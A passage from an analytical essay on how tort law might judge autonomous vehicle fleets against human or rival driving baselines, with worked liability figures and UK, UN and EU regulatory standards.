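- If the operating system malfunctions because of a programming error, the maker is again strictly liable. The same goes for hacking by an outsider, with some qualification.
- If the maker fails to provide a reasonably safe design or adequate warnings for deploying the car safely, ordinary products liability applies. Selling a car for roads it cannot handle might be an example.
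- If the maker designs the car to treat its customers and bystanders unequally, it is liable in negligence.

The hardest distinction to draw is between a programming error and the ordinary risk of a working system. In the running example, the fleet hits 12 cyclists while turning. If this happened because a programmer mistyped a number, that is an error, and the maker owes all 12 compensation. If the software learned to drive from recordings with too few cyclists in them, it may be driving exactly as it was trained to, and the maker could say that nothing malfunctioned, even though the cyclists' injuries are the same.

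American law does not settle the point. *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, an article summarised on a website of the American Law Institute, criticises the Institute's current definition, under which a malfunction is a departure from the product's design and so from what the manufacturer intended. A flaw that the software learned is part of its design, so it would probably not qualify. It might well qualify under an older test based on what consumers expect, because nobody expects a car to steer into a cyclist in plain view. If courts went further and treated all 30 crashes that an attentive human would have avoided as malfunctions, Geistfeld's rule would cost the maker as much as the act test does.

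The cyclists might also rely on the duty of equal treatment, since the fleet hits three times as many of them in this way as human drivers would. They would probably need to show that the maker had made them less safe for its customers' convenience, for instance by making the cars turn sooner to save time.

Geistfeld's main complaint about existing law is that makers cannot predict what they will owe, because the rules seem to vary from state to state. He proposes that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration adopt two regulations, one on testing before sale and one on disclosing the premium. In most states, a maker that complied would automatically satisfy the matching duties in tort, and in the others, the federal rules would override the state claims. A maker that broke the regulations would be negligent *per se*, meaning the violation itself establishes the breach.

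### Safety as the price of being judged like a person

Abbott (2018), in *The Reasonable Computer*, gives the accident rate a smaller role. If the rate is good, the machine's supplier is liable only for negligence instead of strictly liable, and the court then judges the particular act. Abbott thinks the current rules are unfair because a person injured by a human worker has to prove negligence, whereas the supplier of a machine that causes the same injury in the same job is strictly liable. This gives businesses a reason to prefer the human worker even if the machine is safer.

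Abbott illustrates the boundaries of his rule with cranes. If a crane operator mistakes the drop-off point and drops a steel frame on a passer-by, the operator has been careless and is liable in negligence. If a flawed crane tips over in normal use, its manufacturer is strictly liable, however much care it took. If an unmanned crane run by a computer mistakes the drop-off point and drops the frame, current law applies strict liability, as it does to the crane that tipped over. Abbott would apply negligence, as with the operator's mistake, because the computer was doing a job that a person could have done. Similarly, his rule covers the software that drives a taxi but leaves the engine under strict liability, because no person could do the engine's job.

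To qualify, the maker must prove that its machine is safer on average than a person, by the usual civil standard of a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not). Plaintiffs may then challenge the maker's figures with data from actual driving. In Abbott's example, Tesla predicts one death every 200 million miles, but plaintiffs show that its cars have caused one every 50 million, so the company is again strictly liable. (The 2018 US figures given earlier come to roughly one death every 89 million miles, so Tesla's cars would be safer than human drivers at the predicted rate but more dangerous at the actual one.) Abbott considered protecting any maker that honestly believed its machine was safe, but he thought this would give makers less reason to monitor their products closely after sale.

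That opportunity to reopen the question is an advantage over Geistfeld's test, which depends on data gathered before sale. Test drivers and routes may differ from those after sale. Abbott cautions that early figures from the road can be sparse or skewed, so the newer data are not always better.

Whether a system qualifies for the negligence standard depends only on its overall average. Abbott imagines self-driving cars that are better than people at avoiding collisions in general but worse at avoiding white cars. A driver whose white car is hit would still have to prove negligence, provided that collisions with white cars are not unusually harmful. The previous section's problem of a good average concealing danger to one group is less serious under Abbott's rule, because a system with a good average can still be found negligent in a particular case. His example is diagnostic software that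 outperforms physicians overall but is poor at finding lung cancer. If it misses a tumour that a physician should have found, its maker will probably be liable.

The running example's fleet qualifies easily, with 100 crashes against 400, and its maker then pays $6 million, exactly as under the act test.

A statute would have to specify the threshold, however, because Abbott's wording is ambiguous. The abstract requires a machine safer than "a reasonable person", while the detailed rule requires one safer on average than a person. If, as before, carelessness accounts for 300 of the 400 human crashes, reasonable people would have had 100, the same number as the fleet. The fleet would then crash a quarter as often as the average person but no less often than a reasonable one.

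Abbott defends the more lenient treatment with an example of two cars that each travel 10 billion miles. A human drives one and causes a death every 100 million miles, or 100 in all. A computer ten times as safe drives the other and causes 10, for a total of 110 deaths. Making the computer ten times safer again would reduce the total to 101, while replacing the human with a second copy of the existing computer would reduce it to 20. He concludes that once machines are much safer than people, the law should prioritize getting them into use over perfecting them. The calculation is correct, but Abbott assumes that the human is still driving because of liability.

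The reward for proving that its cars are safe could also be close to nothing for the maker in the running example. Abbott treats products liability as properly strict, and compared with pure strict liability, the negligence rule saves the maker $14 million a year. But many American courts would apply the risk-utility test to driving software. On the earlier figures, the maker would then owe $5.4 million, as under the failure-pattern test, and Abbott's negligence rule would raise that to $6 million. Legal costs might shift the comparison either way, since design cases require expensive experts.

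Whichever law applies, the manufacturer and others in the supply chain would pay, because computers own no property. Abbott proposes eventually reversing the comparison and judging human drivers against computers.

### One rate for everyone

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes judging an algorithm's negligence by its accident rate alone. An algorithm would be negligent if it caused injury at a higher rate than the combined rate for humans and AI doing the same activity. For cars, the measure could be accidents per mile.

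He chooses this mixed baseline over two simpler ones. He argues that judging AI by how reasonable people behave would set the bar too low, because AI can and should do better than people at many tasks. Judging AI only against other AI often doesn't work because an activity may have only one or two systems. Combining people and AI gives a usable figure as soon as the first system arrives.

The mixed baseline is an average weighted by exposure:

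mixed baseline = (human crashes + AI crashes) ÷ (human miles + AI miles)

Suppose people drive 900 million miles a year in the area where the fleet operates, with 4 injury crashes per million miles, or 3,600 in total. The fleet adds 100 crashes over 100 million miles. The mixed baseline is 3,700 crashes over 1,000 million miles, or 3.7 per million. The fleet's rate is 1 per million, so the fleet is not negligent.

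With only one AI system on the road, though, this test is no stricter than the human baseline. An average of two rates always lies between them, so the system's rate is below the average exactly when it is below the human rate. The mixed baseline becomes stricter only once other, safer systems do some of the driving. Until then, Diamantis's objection that human performance is too low a bar also applies to his own rule.

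A company whose AI meets Diamantis's standard is not liable for the accidents the AI causes. In *Mihailis Diamantis on a Negligence Standard for AI*, published by Corporate Crime Reporter in June 2024, the interviewer asked him whether that would be true even if a self-driving car malfunctioned and killed someone. If the AI produces fewer accidents than the current baseline, he replied, "then the answer is yes". If it produces more, the company is liable for the accidents it causes. The interview was based on an earlier version of the article, which Diamantis had posted in October 2023.

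Diamantis's rule goes further than the proposal by Geistfeld, who would keep strict liability for malfunctions however safe the fleet. Taken literally, it would also lead to odd results. If a factory defect made the brakes fail on an ordinary car, an injured pedestrian could recover without proving carelessness, but if the same brakes failed on a driverless car with a good record, she would get nothing. Diamantis may have had only software failures in mind, and a legislature adopting his rule would be wise to state that limit.

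Since the algorithm is negligent if it exceeds the baseline, the plaintiff would presumably have to prove that it did, as plaintiffs must prove breach in other negligence cases. That is a heavy burden for one injured person if the maker holds the mileage records. Abbott's rule avoids the problem by making the company prove its own safety. Cooter and Porat would also put the burden on the defendant in their lapse defense, because the defendant is better placed to supply the evidence. Diamantis expects that states would be the ones to adopt his standard, and notes that they already collect much of the data it needs.

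The rule also measures how often people are hurt, but not how badly. A fleet with half as many injury crashes as human drivers but twice as many deaths would pass, unless the legislature applied the test to deaths separately.

Its most awkward feature is that liability jumps at the threshold. If the running example's fleet caused 399 crashes a year, one fewer than human drivers would have, its maker would owe nothing. If it caused 401, the maker would be liable for all of them and owe $80.2 million, even though a difference of two crashes in 100 million miles could easily be chance.

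### Charging only for the excess

Another kind of rule avoids this jump by charging the maker only for harm above the threshold. In their article on lapses, Cooter and Porat briefly suggest such a rule for defendants who cause harm repeatedly, such as hospitals. If a hospital's patients suffer *n* units of harm in a year, and would have suffered *m* units had the hospital taken reasonable care, the hospital pays for *n* − *m*. A court does not have to work out which patients the hospital's carelessness injured.

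Cooter and Porat (2005), in *Total Liability for Excessive Harm*, had already worked through the economics, using a factory whose smoke does 150 units of damage to its neighbours. Precautions costing 15 would reduce the damage by 30. Producing less, at a cost of 10 in lost profit, would reduce it by another 20. Both steps are worth taking, so the best achievable level of damage is 100. They compare what the owner would do under three rules:

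| Rule | What the owner does | Damage that remains | What the owner pays, including prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Takes precautions and produces less | 100 | 125 |
| Negligence | Takes precautions only | 120 | 15 |
| Liability for excess harm | Takes precautions and produces less | 100 | 25 |

Under the negligence rule, the owner who takes the precautions counts as careful and owes nothing, so he has no reason to cut production. Liability for excess harm leads to the same level of damage as strict liability but costs the owner much less, because the neighbours bear the remaining 100 units of damage themselves. Cooter and Porat recognise that this makes opening a factory somewhat too attractive, and they would correct for it with a tax on each factory equal to the damage it does when running as well as it should.

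Their threshold is the best achievable level of harm, regardless of how people perform. In the running example, the maker could prevent 27 crashes for less than the harm they cause, so the best achievable number is 73. The maker would owe for those 27, again $5.4 million. If a legislature instead set the threshold at the human baseline of 400, the maker would owe nothing.

The human baseline is much easier to find. To arrive at 73, someone has to know what every possible fix would cost and how many crashes it would prevent, and a court that knew all this could apply the failure-pattern test directly. Cooter and Porat show that if the authorities mistakenly set the target too low, they will charge defendants who did everything they should have.

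The rule also sets a total without determining who should get the money, since the 27 excess crashes need not be 27 specific crashes. If the court divided the $5.4 million equally among all 100 injured people, each would receive $54,000 for a loss of $200,000. A cyclist hit by a car that should have detected her would receive the same amount as someone whose crash nobody could have prevented.

The 2005 paper is mainly about a more drastic version, for cases where nobody can tell who caused what. If five factories together release 600 units of pollution into a river and the target is 500, each factory owes for the entire excess of 100, including the part the others caused. The paper treats this as impractical for car accidents because there are too many drivers. A robotaxi company's crashes are also easy enough to trace to it, so the single-defendant version is the relevant one here.

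### The rules applied to three fleets

The running example's fleet is so much safer than human drivers that it passes nearly every test, which hides some of the differences between the tests. The next table adds two worse fleets that travel the same 100 million miles, one with 300 injury crashes a year and one with 500. In all three fleets, an attentive human would have avoided 30 per cent of the crashes, and the maker could have prevented 27 per cent for less than the cost of the harm. Each crash still costs $200,000, and human drivers would still have had 400 crashes. The table shows what the maker pays injured people in a year, assuming nothing malfunctions.

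| Rule | Who must prove what | 100 crashes | 300 crashes | 500 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Plaintiff: the fleet caused the injury | $20 million | $60 million | $100 million |
| Act test | Plaintiff: a reasonable human would have avoided the crash | $6 million | $18 million | $30 million |
| Geistfeld | Maker, in practice: the fleet is at least twice as safe as conventional vehicles | $0 | Up to $60 million | Up to $100 million |
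| Abbott | Maker: the fleet is safer than a person on average. Plaintiff: the act was careless | $6 million | $18 million | $100 million |
| Diamantis | Probably the plaintiff: the fleet's rate is above the mixed baseline | $0 | $0 | $100 million |
| Excess harm above the human baseline | Probably the plaintiff: the size of the excess | $0 | $0 | $20 million |
| Excess harm above the best achievable level | Probably the plaintiff: the size of the excess | $5.4 million | $16.2 million | $27 million |

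The professors disagree about the fleet with 300 crashes. It is a quarter safer than human drivers, which is enough for Abbott and Diamantis but well short of Geistfeld's factor of two. Geistfeld's figures are upper limits because a maker that misses his threshold loses only its protection, and plaintiffs might still have to show what was wrong with the design. If the federal testing rule were in force, though, they could argue that the maker should never have sold the cars, which would make it liable for every crash.

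Abbott's figure for the worst fleet depends on his view that products liability is fully strict. If courts instead applied the risk-utility test to that fleet, its maker would pay $27 million, less than the $30 million it would owe under negligence, so failing the safety test would save it money.

The table does not show that the rules differ in whom they compensate for injuries caused by the original fleet. Abbott's rule fully compensates the 30 people whom a careful driver would not have hurt. Diamantis's rule leaves all 100 injured people to rely on their own insurance, and so does Geistfeld's unless a court finds a malfunction or one of his other exceptions applies. A legislator who thinks the cyclist should recover from the maker can use a rate test to decide which branch of law governs her claim, as Abbott does, but not to decide whether the claim succeeds.

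### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute's principles will not be binding, but judges often follow its work on tort law, so its choice among these rules would matter. The project page for *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists Geistfeld and Ramakrishnan first among the people involved. It also lists Diamantis, Wagner, Choi, Abraham, Sharkey, Goldberg and Zipursky, as well as employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so most sides of the argument are represented.

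The American Law Institute has neither endorsed nor rejected a rate test in its public statements. Its drafts are available only to members and project participants, and it scheduled an online meeting about one of them for 26 June 2026. When the project began, Geistfeld mentioned "the reasonably safe performance of AI systems" as a question that principles could help with.

The law firm Ballard Spahr's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026) summarises a podcast interview in which Geistfeld said the project is trying to work out what existing law would require once properly adapted to AI. He stressed that AI systems behave probabilistically, and compared the difficulties ahead with those in lawsuits over drugs, toxic substances and medical malpractice. Courts in drug and toxic-substance cases are used to statistics, but mostly as evidence of causation, such as whether a chemical gave the plaintiff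 cancer. Using statistics to decide whether the defendant was careless would be a further step, and nothing in the summary commits the project to it.

The two leaders' own writings also differ. Geistfeld's 2017 rule is based on the performance of the whole fleet. Ramakrishnan wants courts to develop a malfunction doctrine within negligence law, under which a single episode could be enough. If an AI model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly fell short of the safe performance people could legitimately expect, the plaintiff could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. The developer's good overall record would not prevent this.

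The Institute warns that posts on its project website do not necessarily represent its position, and an article that one leader wrote in 2017 is even weaker evidence of that position. Ballard Spahr expects courts and policymakers to face these questions long before the Institute publishes a final volume.

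## Choosing the comparator: average people, careful people or rival systems

Geistfeld, Abbott and Diamantis all measure a fleet against traffic as it is now, drunk drivers included. A legislature could change the comparator to the average human, a careful human, a human helped by modern safety technology, a rival AI system, or the maker's own later software. A fleet with the same crash record can pass or fail depending on that choice.

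### The average of everyone on the road

The average driver is the easiest comparator to calculate, because police and insurers count crashes whether or not the driver was impaired. It is also suitable for estimating whether injuries would fall if self-driving cars replaced a typical mix of human drivers.

In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry concluded that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, a condition it called a positive balance of risks. If the cars meet that condition, risks that no technology can remove are not a reason to keep them off the road. The commission didn't specify how much less harm they must cause. It also put the protection of individuals above utilitarian calculation, so it might not have accepted Goodall's vehicle, which saved 900 lives on balance but killed 100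 more pedestrians. Its report addressed licensing and left open whether an injured person can recover damages.

Families for Safe Streets thinks the average is far too low a standard. Its policy counsel, Marco Conner, writing in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, compares it to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. The group's tenfold standard also requires that a system never be worse than human drivers in any of its operating domains, the kinds of road, weather and other conditions its makers built it for. A maker could not offset bad driving in rain with good driving in sunshine. But the rule would not necessarily protect the cyclists in the running example. The fleet could triple the danger they face from turning cars and still beat human drivers on city streets in dry weather, because that domain's average also covers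 every other kind of crash.

### Taking impaired drivers out of the baseline

An average can also describe most drivers poorly. Suppose drunk, exhausted or distracted people drive 20 million of the 100 million human miles in the running example and cause 200 of the 400 injury crashes. Their rate is 10 crashes per million miles. Everyone else causes the other 200 crashes over 80 million miles, a rate of 2.5. The average of 4 is well above the rate for 80% of the miles driven.

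The next table tests two fleets that each travel 100 million miles. One is the previous section's fleet, which has 300 crashes, and the other has 225.

| Human baseline | Calculation | Crashes per million miles | Fleet with 225 crashes (2.25) | Fleet with 300 crashes (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 400 ÷ 100 | 4 | Passes | Passes |
| Unimpaired drivers | 200 ÷ 80 | 2.5 | Passes | Fails |
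| Unimpaired drivers, with a counting error | 200 ÷ 100 | 2 | Fails | Fails |

The fleet with 300 crashes is a quarter safer than the average driver and a fifth more dangerous than a sober, attentive one. The last row shows the easy mistake of removing the impaired drivers' crashes but not their miles. This makes the remaining drivers look safer than they are, so the fleet with 225 crashes fails. The mistake is hard to avoid in practice because a police report may record that a driver was drunk, but nobody records how many miles drunk people drove without crashing.

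Whether the fleet with 300 crashes makes the roads safer depends on whose driving it replaces. If all its passengers would otherwise have driven themselves while sober and attentive, they would have had 250 crashes, so the fleet adds 50. If they would all have driven drunk or distracted, they would have had 1,000, so it prevents 700. A taxi service that is busiest when the bars close may replace many drunk drivers, and so may prevent crashes overall even if it crashes more often than sober, attentive drivers do.

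Sober people also speed and follow too closely, so removing impaired drivers does not leave only careful ones. In the running example, reasonable drivers had 1 crash per million miles, and both fleets in the table have far higher crash rates.

### Careful and competent drivers in British law

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to write a Statement of Safety Principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and road safety in Great Britain should be better with them than without them.

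The second aim is needed even though careful drivers are safer than average ones, because a fleet that drives as safely as a careful person can still make the roads more dangerous by adding trips. Suppose a fleet has 1 crash per million miles and drives 100 million miles. Only 20 million of those miles replace driving by sober, attentive people, who would have had 50 crashes. The rest are trips that passengers would have made by train or not made at all. The fleet therefore causes 100 crashes and prevents 50. The first aim is needed for the opposite case, in which a mediocre system improves the average only because many human drivers are worse.

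The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* describes the careful and competent driver as the legal benchmark for human driving. British motorists who fall below it already commit the offence of careless driving. In their review before the Act, the Law Commissions, the official law reform bodies, consulted on two other standards. One was a human driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and the other was being safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else, and the commissions left the choice to ministers.

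The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation published in June with a draft of the principles, sets the minimum at the safety level of careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher standard. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence found that unambitious. The department replies that nobody has defined a driver who is better than careful and competent, and that a stricter British rule would depart from international ones and delay the safety benefits. In six workshops with the public, it found moderate support for the benchmark. Participants accepted it more readily once they understood that it was above the standard of the average driver.

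The draft contains ten principles, mostly about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, and interacting safely with cyclists and pedestrians. The department considered and rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. There are too few self-driving vehicles in Britain to produce enough data, crash risk varies between types of road, and some police forces have had problems with their records. A crash rate can also be measured only once the vehicles are in use, which is too late to help decide whether to authorise them.

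These are good reasons not to make a number the test for authorisation, but they are less persuasive for the annual report on the fleet's performance, which the Act also requires. The minister will need to estimate what human drivers would have done in order to say whether the roads are safer than they would otherwise have been. The department expects vehicles that behave carefully and competently to be as safe collectively as careful drivers. That may be true, but a vehicle can behave well through a long assessment and still fail in a situation the assessors did not think of.

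The running example's fleet shows how the behavioural and statistical readings can lead to different conclusions. Its rate of 1 crash per million miles matches that of careful drivers. Yet an attentive person would have avoided 30 of its 100 crashes, and a car that repeatedly turns across cyclists' paths is hard to reconcile with a principle about interacting safely with vulnerable road users, or with another against any disproportionate increase in risk to one group of road users.

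Under the tenth principle, a maker that relies on statistics should use human data that comes from comparable places and circumstances and is sufficiently representative of British drivers who are "unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". The maker of the 300-crash fleet therefore could not rely on the all-driver average. Waymo could not rely on its insurance study alone either, because the study compares its cars with the general driving population in another country. The department treats such results as evidence about average drivers.

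The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The principles were still a draft when MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November. *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules* (Salisbury, 2026) reports the Institute of the Motor Industry's complaint that the principles set no competence requirement for the technicians who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. Parliament must still approve the final version, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Driverless Vehicles* (2025). In December 2025 the government planned to bring the whole Act into operation in the second half of 2027.

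### The same driver in UN and EU rules

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted two parallel texts on automated driving that use the same comparator. Both require a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026). The texts cover systems that do all the driving under the conditions they are designed for, including those that can ask a person to take over.

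One text, UN Regulation No. 185, will bind countries that approve vehicles before sale and have accepted it, such as Japan and the members of the European Union. It was not yet in force at the start of December 2026. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. The other is a technical standard for countries such as the United States, Canada and China, which each decide whether to adopt it into law.

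The UN texts do not specify how fast a careful driver reacts or how often one crashes. A Japanese official told the forum that the texts rely less on strict pass/fail criteria than on the maker's safety management, documented safety case and monitoring of cars in use. The session report is reproduced with the *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026) of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts the forum. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance the British government proposed in May 2026, under which each maker would explain how it determines and applies the concept of a careful driver. A maker could use a model of a reference driver or a list of behaviours like the one in Britain's draft.

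This flexibility lets regulators approve very different systems under one rule, but it also lets makers define the driver they must match. Two companies could both show that their cars equal a careful and competent driver while assuming different reaction times. A court would need to know which driver each company assumed before using either approval as evidence of reasonable care. The Dutch vehicle authority has one of the more demanding definitions of a careful and competent driver. According to the Department for Transport, the authority assesses automated lane keeping against someone skilled enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

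The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires makers to show that their systems are free of unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. It suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though makers may use other measures. At an average speed of 30 miles per hour, that limit equals about 0.33 deaths per 100 million miles. The American rate in 2018 was 1.13, more than three times as high. Sandhu and colleagues expect the EU to add UN Regulation No. 185 to its approval system, which would bring the careful human driver standard into EU law alongside the suggested limit.

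### Turning a careful driver into a calculation

To test software against a careful driver in thousands of simulated situations, engineers need to specify what that driver would do in each. An earlier UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, includes a simple model of how the driver responds when another car cuts in ahead. Once the other car has moved far enough sideways to make the cut-in clear, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. Braking then builds over 0.6 seconds to about three quarters of the acceleration of gravity. A collision that this driver would have avoided counts as preventable, and the system should avoid it too.

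Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 metres per second (about 67 miles per hour) when a car travelling at 20 moves into its lane, so the gap shrinks by 10 metres every second. The model driver loses 11.5 metres of the gap before braking, about 5.5 metres while the braking builds, and about 4 more before the speeds are equal. A careful driver therefore avoids the collision if the gap is more than about 21 metres. If the model driver took half a second longer to react, the gap would have to be more than about 26 metres. Whether the system is required to avoid a collision when the gap is between those two distances depends entirely on the assumed human reaction time.

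Waymo uses a more elaborate reference driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), which represents a person who is never drunk, tired or looking away but still needs time to react. In the model, this reaction time depends on how quickly evidence builds up that another road user is doing something unexpected. The evidence builds up faster when a car swerves abruptly than when it drifts slowly. Waymo's researchers fitted the model to the response times of real people in recorded crashes and near-crashes.

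In 2022 Waymo's researchers compared the reference driver with the company's software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. They put each in the position of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The reference driver avoided 62.5 per cent of the collisions and the software 75 per cent. When the researchers also accounted for the severity of the remaining collisions, they found that the reference driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 per cent and the software by 93 per cent.

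Paying attention would therefore have prevented most of these crashes, and the software's advantage over an attentive person was much smaller than its advantage over the drivers who crashed. But the method is biased because every case in the set involves a fatal crash by a human driver. It omits situations that people handle easily but software may misread, such as a police officer waving traffic past a fire, because there is no human crash to reconstruct.

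Comparing such models with real drivers also shows what they leave out. If a model collides in a near-miss that an ordinary person escaped, it is too slow to represent careful driving, and a system that only matched it would do worse than ordinary people in that situation. If it avoids almost every collision, it sets a standard no real driver could meet. But fitting a model to reaction times tests only how it behaves in the last seconds before a collision. Careful drivers prevent many crashes much earlier, by slowing down near a school or leaving a longer gap in rain, and a model that starts only once the danger has appeared omits these precautions.

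### A person helped by modern safety technology

The British draft specifies the human driver and the place, but not the car. If the baseline comes from cars of all ages, a new automated fleet may benefit from the risk subsidy that Koopman and Widen describe.

Suppose emergency braking and similar features would cut human drivers' crashes by 30 per cent. The all-driver baseline would then drop from 4 crashes per million miles to 2.8, and the fleet with 300 crashes would fail, even though it crashes less often than drivers on the road today.

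In *Automated Driving and Product Liability*, Bryant Walker Smith (2017) anticipates that a plaintiff hurt in a crash that a human could have prevented might argue that a reasonable design would have kept the human driver and added the safety system. The argument has some force where the buyer was choosing between an automated car and a new conventional one, but less where the alternative was an old car, because a robotaxi that replaces an old car prevents crashes regardless of what newer cars can do.

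Smith also explains why drivers and assistance features together may perform worse than expected in theory. Drivers who learn that their cars brake by themselves may pay less attention, and a panicking driver may steer against an emergency system designed to avoid a crash. At some point, removing the human could be safer than sharing control. The baseline should therefore come from the crash records of people who drive such cars, rather than from adding each feature's theoretical benefit to the performance of a perfectly attentive driver. Those records still need careful interpretation, because people who buy new cars may differ from other drivers.

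### Rival systems

Comparing AI systems with each other addresses Wagner's complaint that human abilities are the wrong measure for software. It also keeps some pressure on makers after every system on the market is safer than people. Once all fleets crash at most a quarter as often as human drivers, they all meet a human baseline, so it can't be used to distinguish good fleets from poor ones.

Smith predicts that courts will find that an automated system performed unreasonably if either a human driver or a comparable automated system could have done better in the same circumstances. In his example, a driver runs a stop sign and hits another car. Nobody would blame a person driving the second car, but a jury might expect software to have detected that the first car was not slowing down and moved out of the way.

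Plaintiffs would benefit if they could recover by showing that either a human or a comparable system would have avoided the crash. In the running example, a human would have avoided 30 of the crashes. If a comparable system could have seen the 15 pedestrians hit in the dark, the maker would be liable for 45 crashes, or $9 million a year. That is more than the maker would owe under either the act test or the failure-pattern test, and the money would compensate everyone covered by either test.

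Wagner objects to taking the comparison with rivals too far. In his summary for Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability*, he argues that if courts compare algorithms with one another, only products running the best algorithm would meet the standard. Every other manufacturer would pay in full for the accidents its products cause, and he doubts that fair competition could survive.

Two hypothetical fleets each drive 100 million miles a year in the same conditions. Fleet A has 100 injury crashes and Fleet B has 110, while human drivers would have had 400. At $200,000 a crash, B's 10 extra crashes cost $2 million a year, or 2 cents a mile. But under the best-rival test, A pays nothing and B pays for all 110 of its crashes, which is $22 million a year, or 22 cents a mile. B could go out of business for being slightly less safe than A, and its passengers might go back to driving themselves.

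A tolerance band would soften this. If the law required a fleet to be within 25 per cent of the best, B would pass and C would fail. The band would also allow for differences that may be due to chance or slightly harder routes. Liability would still jump at the threshold.

Charging only for the excess, as Cooter and Porat suggest for hospitals, would remove the jump. B would owe $2 million for its 10 extra crashes and C would owe $10 million for its 50. Each would owe less with every improvement, and neither would pay out of proportion to its shortcoming. But A would owe nothing even if it had ignored a cheap fix.

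Design-defect law offers a third approach, the risk-utility test. According to Smith, a system's good record elsewhere is generally irrelevant under this test. A rival's performance is evidence of what is feasible. If Fleet A detects cyclists with a sensor that Fleet B could have installed for $500,000, a cyclist hit by Fleet B has a strong case. Her case is weaker if A's advantage comes from ten years of driving data that B could not obtain.

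This version largely answers Wagner's objection. B pays only for those of the 110 crashes that a reasonable change would have prevented. Several makers can meet the standard at once, and the safest one can fail it. If A's fleet is the safest overall but B's handles roadworks better, A can ignore the problem under the best-rival test. Under a test of feasible alternatives, people injured by A's vehicles at roadworks could use B's system as evidence that A could have done better. A court would still have to check that A could adopt B's solution without losing what makes its own system safer elsewhere, because a system that combines every rival's greatest strength may be impossible to build.

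European law already rejects judging a product solely against its best rival. Under the EU's new product liability directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one is already on the market or arrives later. The earlier directive, in force when Wagner was writing, applied this rule only to better products that came later. A claimant can still use the better product as evidence, but must show more than its superiority.

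### The maker's own later version

The last comparator is the same company's next software release. This avoids many of the difficulties of comparing rivals, because the old and new versions can run in the same cars on the same streets, and the maker can replay the recorded crash to see whether the new version would have avoided it. The maker also can't easily claim that the improvement was beyond its abilities.

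Smith describes a minor example from February 2016. One of Google's experimental cars tried to merge into a lane ahead of a bus. The software predicted that the bus would yield, and so did the test driver, who did not intervene. The bus kept going, and the two vehicles collided. Google then changed the software to predict less often that buses and other large vehicles would yield.

A comparison with a human might excuse the car, since the person in it made the same prediction. A comparison with the updated software looks worse for Google, but it can mislead in two ways. Google learned from the collision that its cars predicted too often that buses would yield, so the update does not prove that Google should have known this beforehand. The update also made a similar manoeuvre less likely without ruling it out, so the new software might have merged into the same gap.

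American federal courts generally do not let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident to prove negligence or a design defect, partly to avoid discouraging such repairs. They may admit the evidence for another purpose, such as showing that a change was feasible when the maker disputes it. The EU directive's rule about better products also covers updates. These protections make sense for lessons the maker could have learned only from the crash. They are less appealing if the maker had finished the better version in March but left it off half its cars for convenience, and one of those cars hit a cyclist in April. The cyclist's lawyer could argue without hindsight that the maker could have prevented the crash, because the software that would have done so was already running in the rest of the fleet.

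## Measuring the two rates so that they can be compared

Whichever comparator a legislature chooses, the comparison requires two crash rates, and the counts come from different sources. Most data on crashes by human drivers comes from police reports. For automated vehicles, the main source is the companies, which have had to report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) since 2021 under a rule called the Standing General Order. Human drivers usually don't report minor scrapes, but robotaxi companies had to report them for the rule's first four years.

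### Counting the same harm on both sides

The first step is to define the harm, and the result can depend heavily on the definition. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reviewed companies' descriptions of 977 incidents between July 2021 and December 2024. The study was done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. About a quarter of the incidents did not qualify because they happened off public roads, happened with a human driving, or were hardly crashes, such as a parking gate's arm hitting a car. For the remaining 736, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its side. They answered yes for 80, maybe for 79 and no for 577.

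Waymo's cars had 372 of those 736 incidents while driving about 50 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. The table compares Waymo with human drivers under three definitions of a crash.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
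| Those a reasonable person would or might report | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Only those a reasonable person would report | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

Teoh and colleagues use the middle row. The top row is unfair to Waymo because it compares every Waymo crash, however minor, with only the human crashes that were reported to the police. The other two rows differ because of 39 doubtful cases, and counting them all against Waymo is the cautious choice.

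One weakness of this method is that the companies write the descriptions. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) used a language model to apply a similar reasonable-person test to a larger set of reports. Among crashes where another part of the report named a police agency, the model still classed 47 per cent as not reportable, nearly always because the description didn't mention the police.

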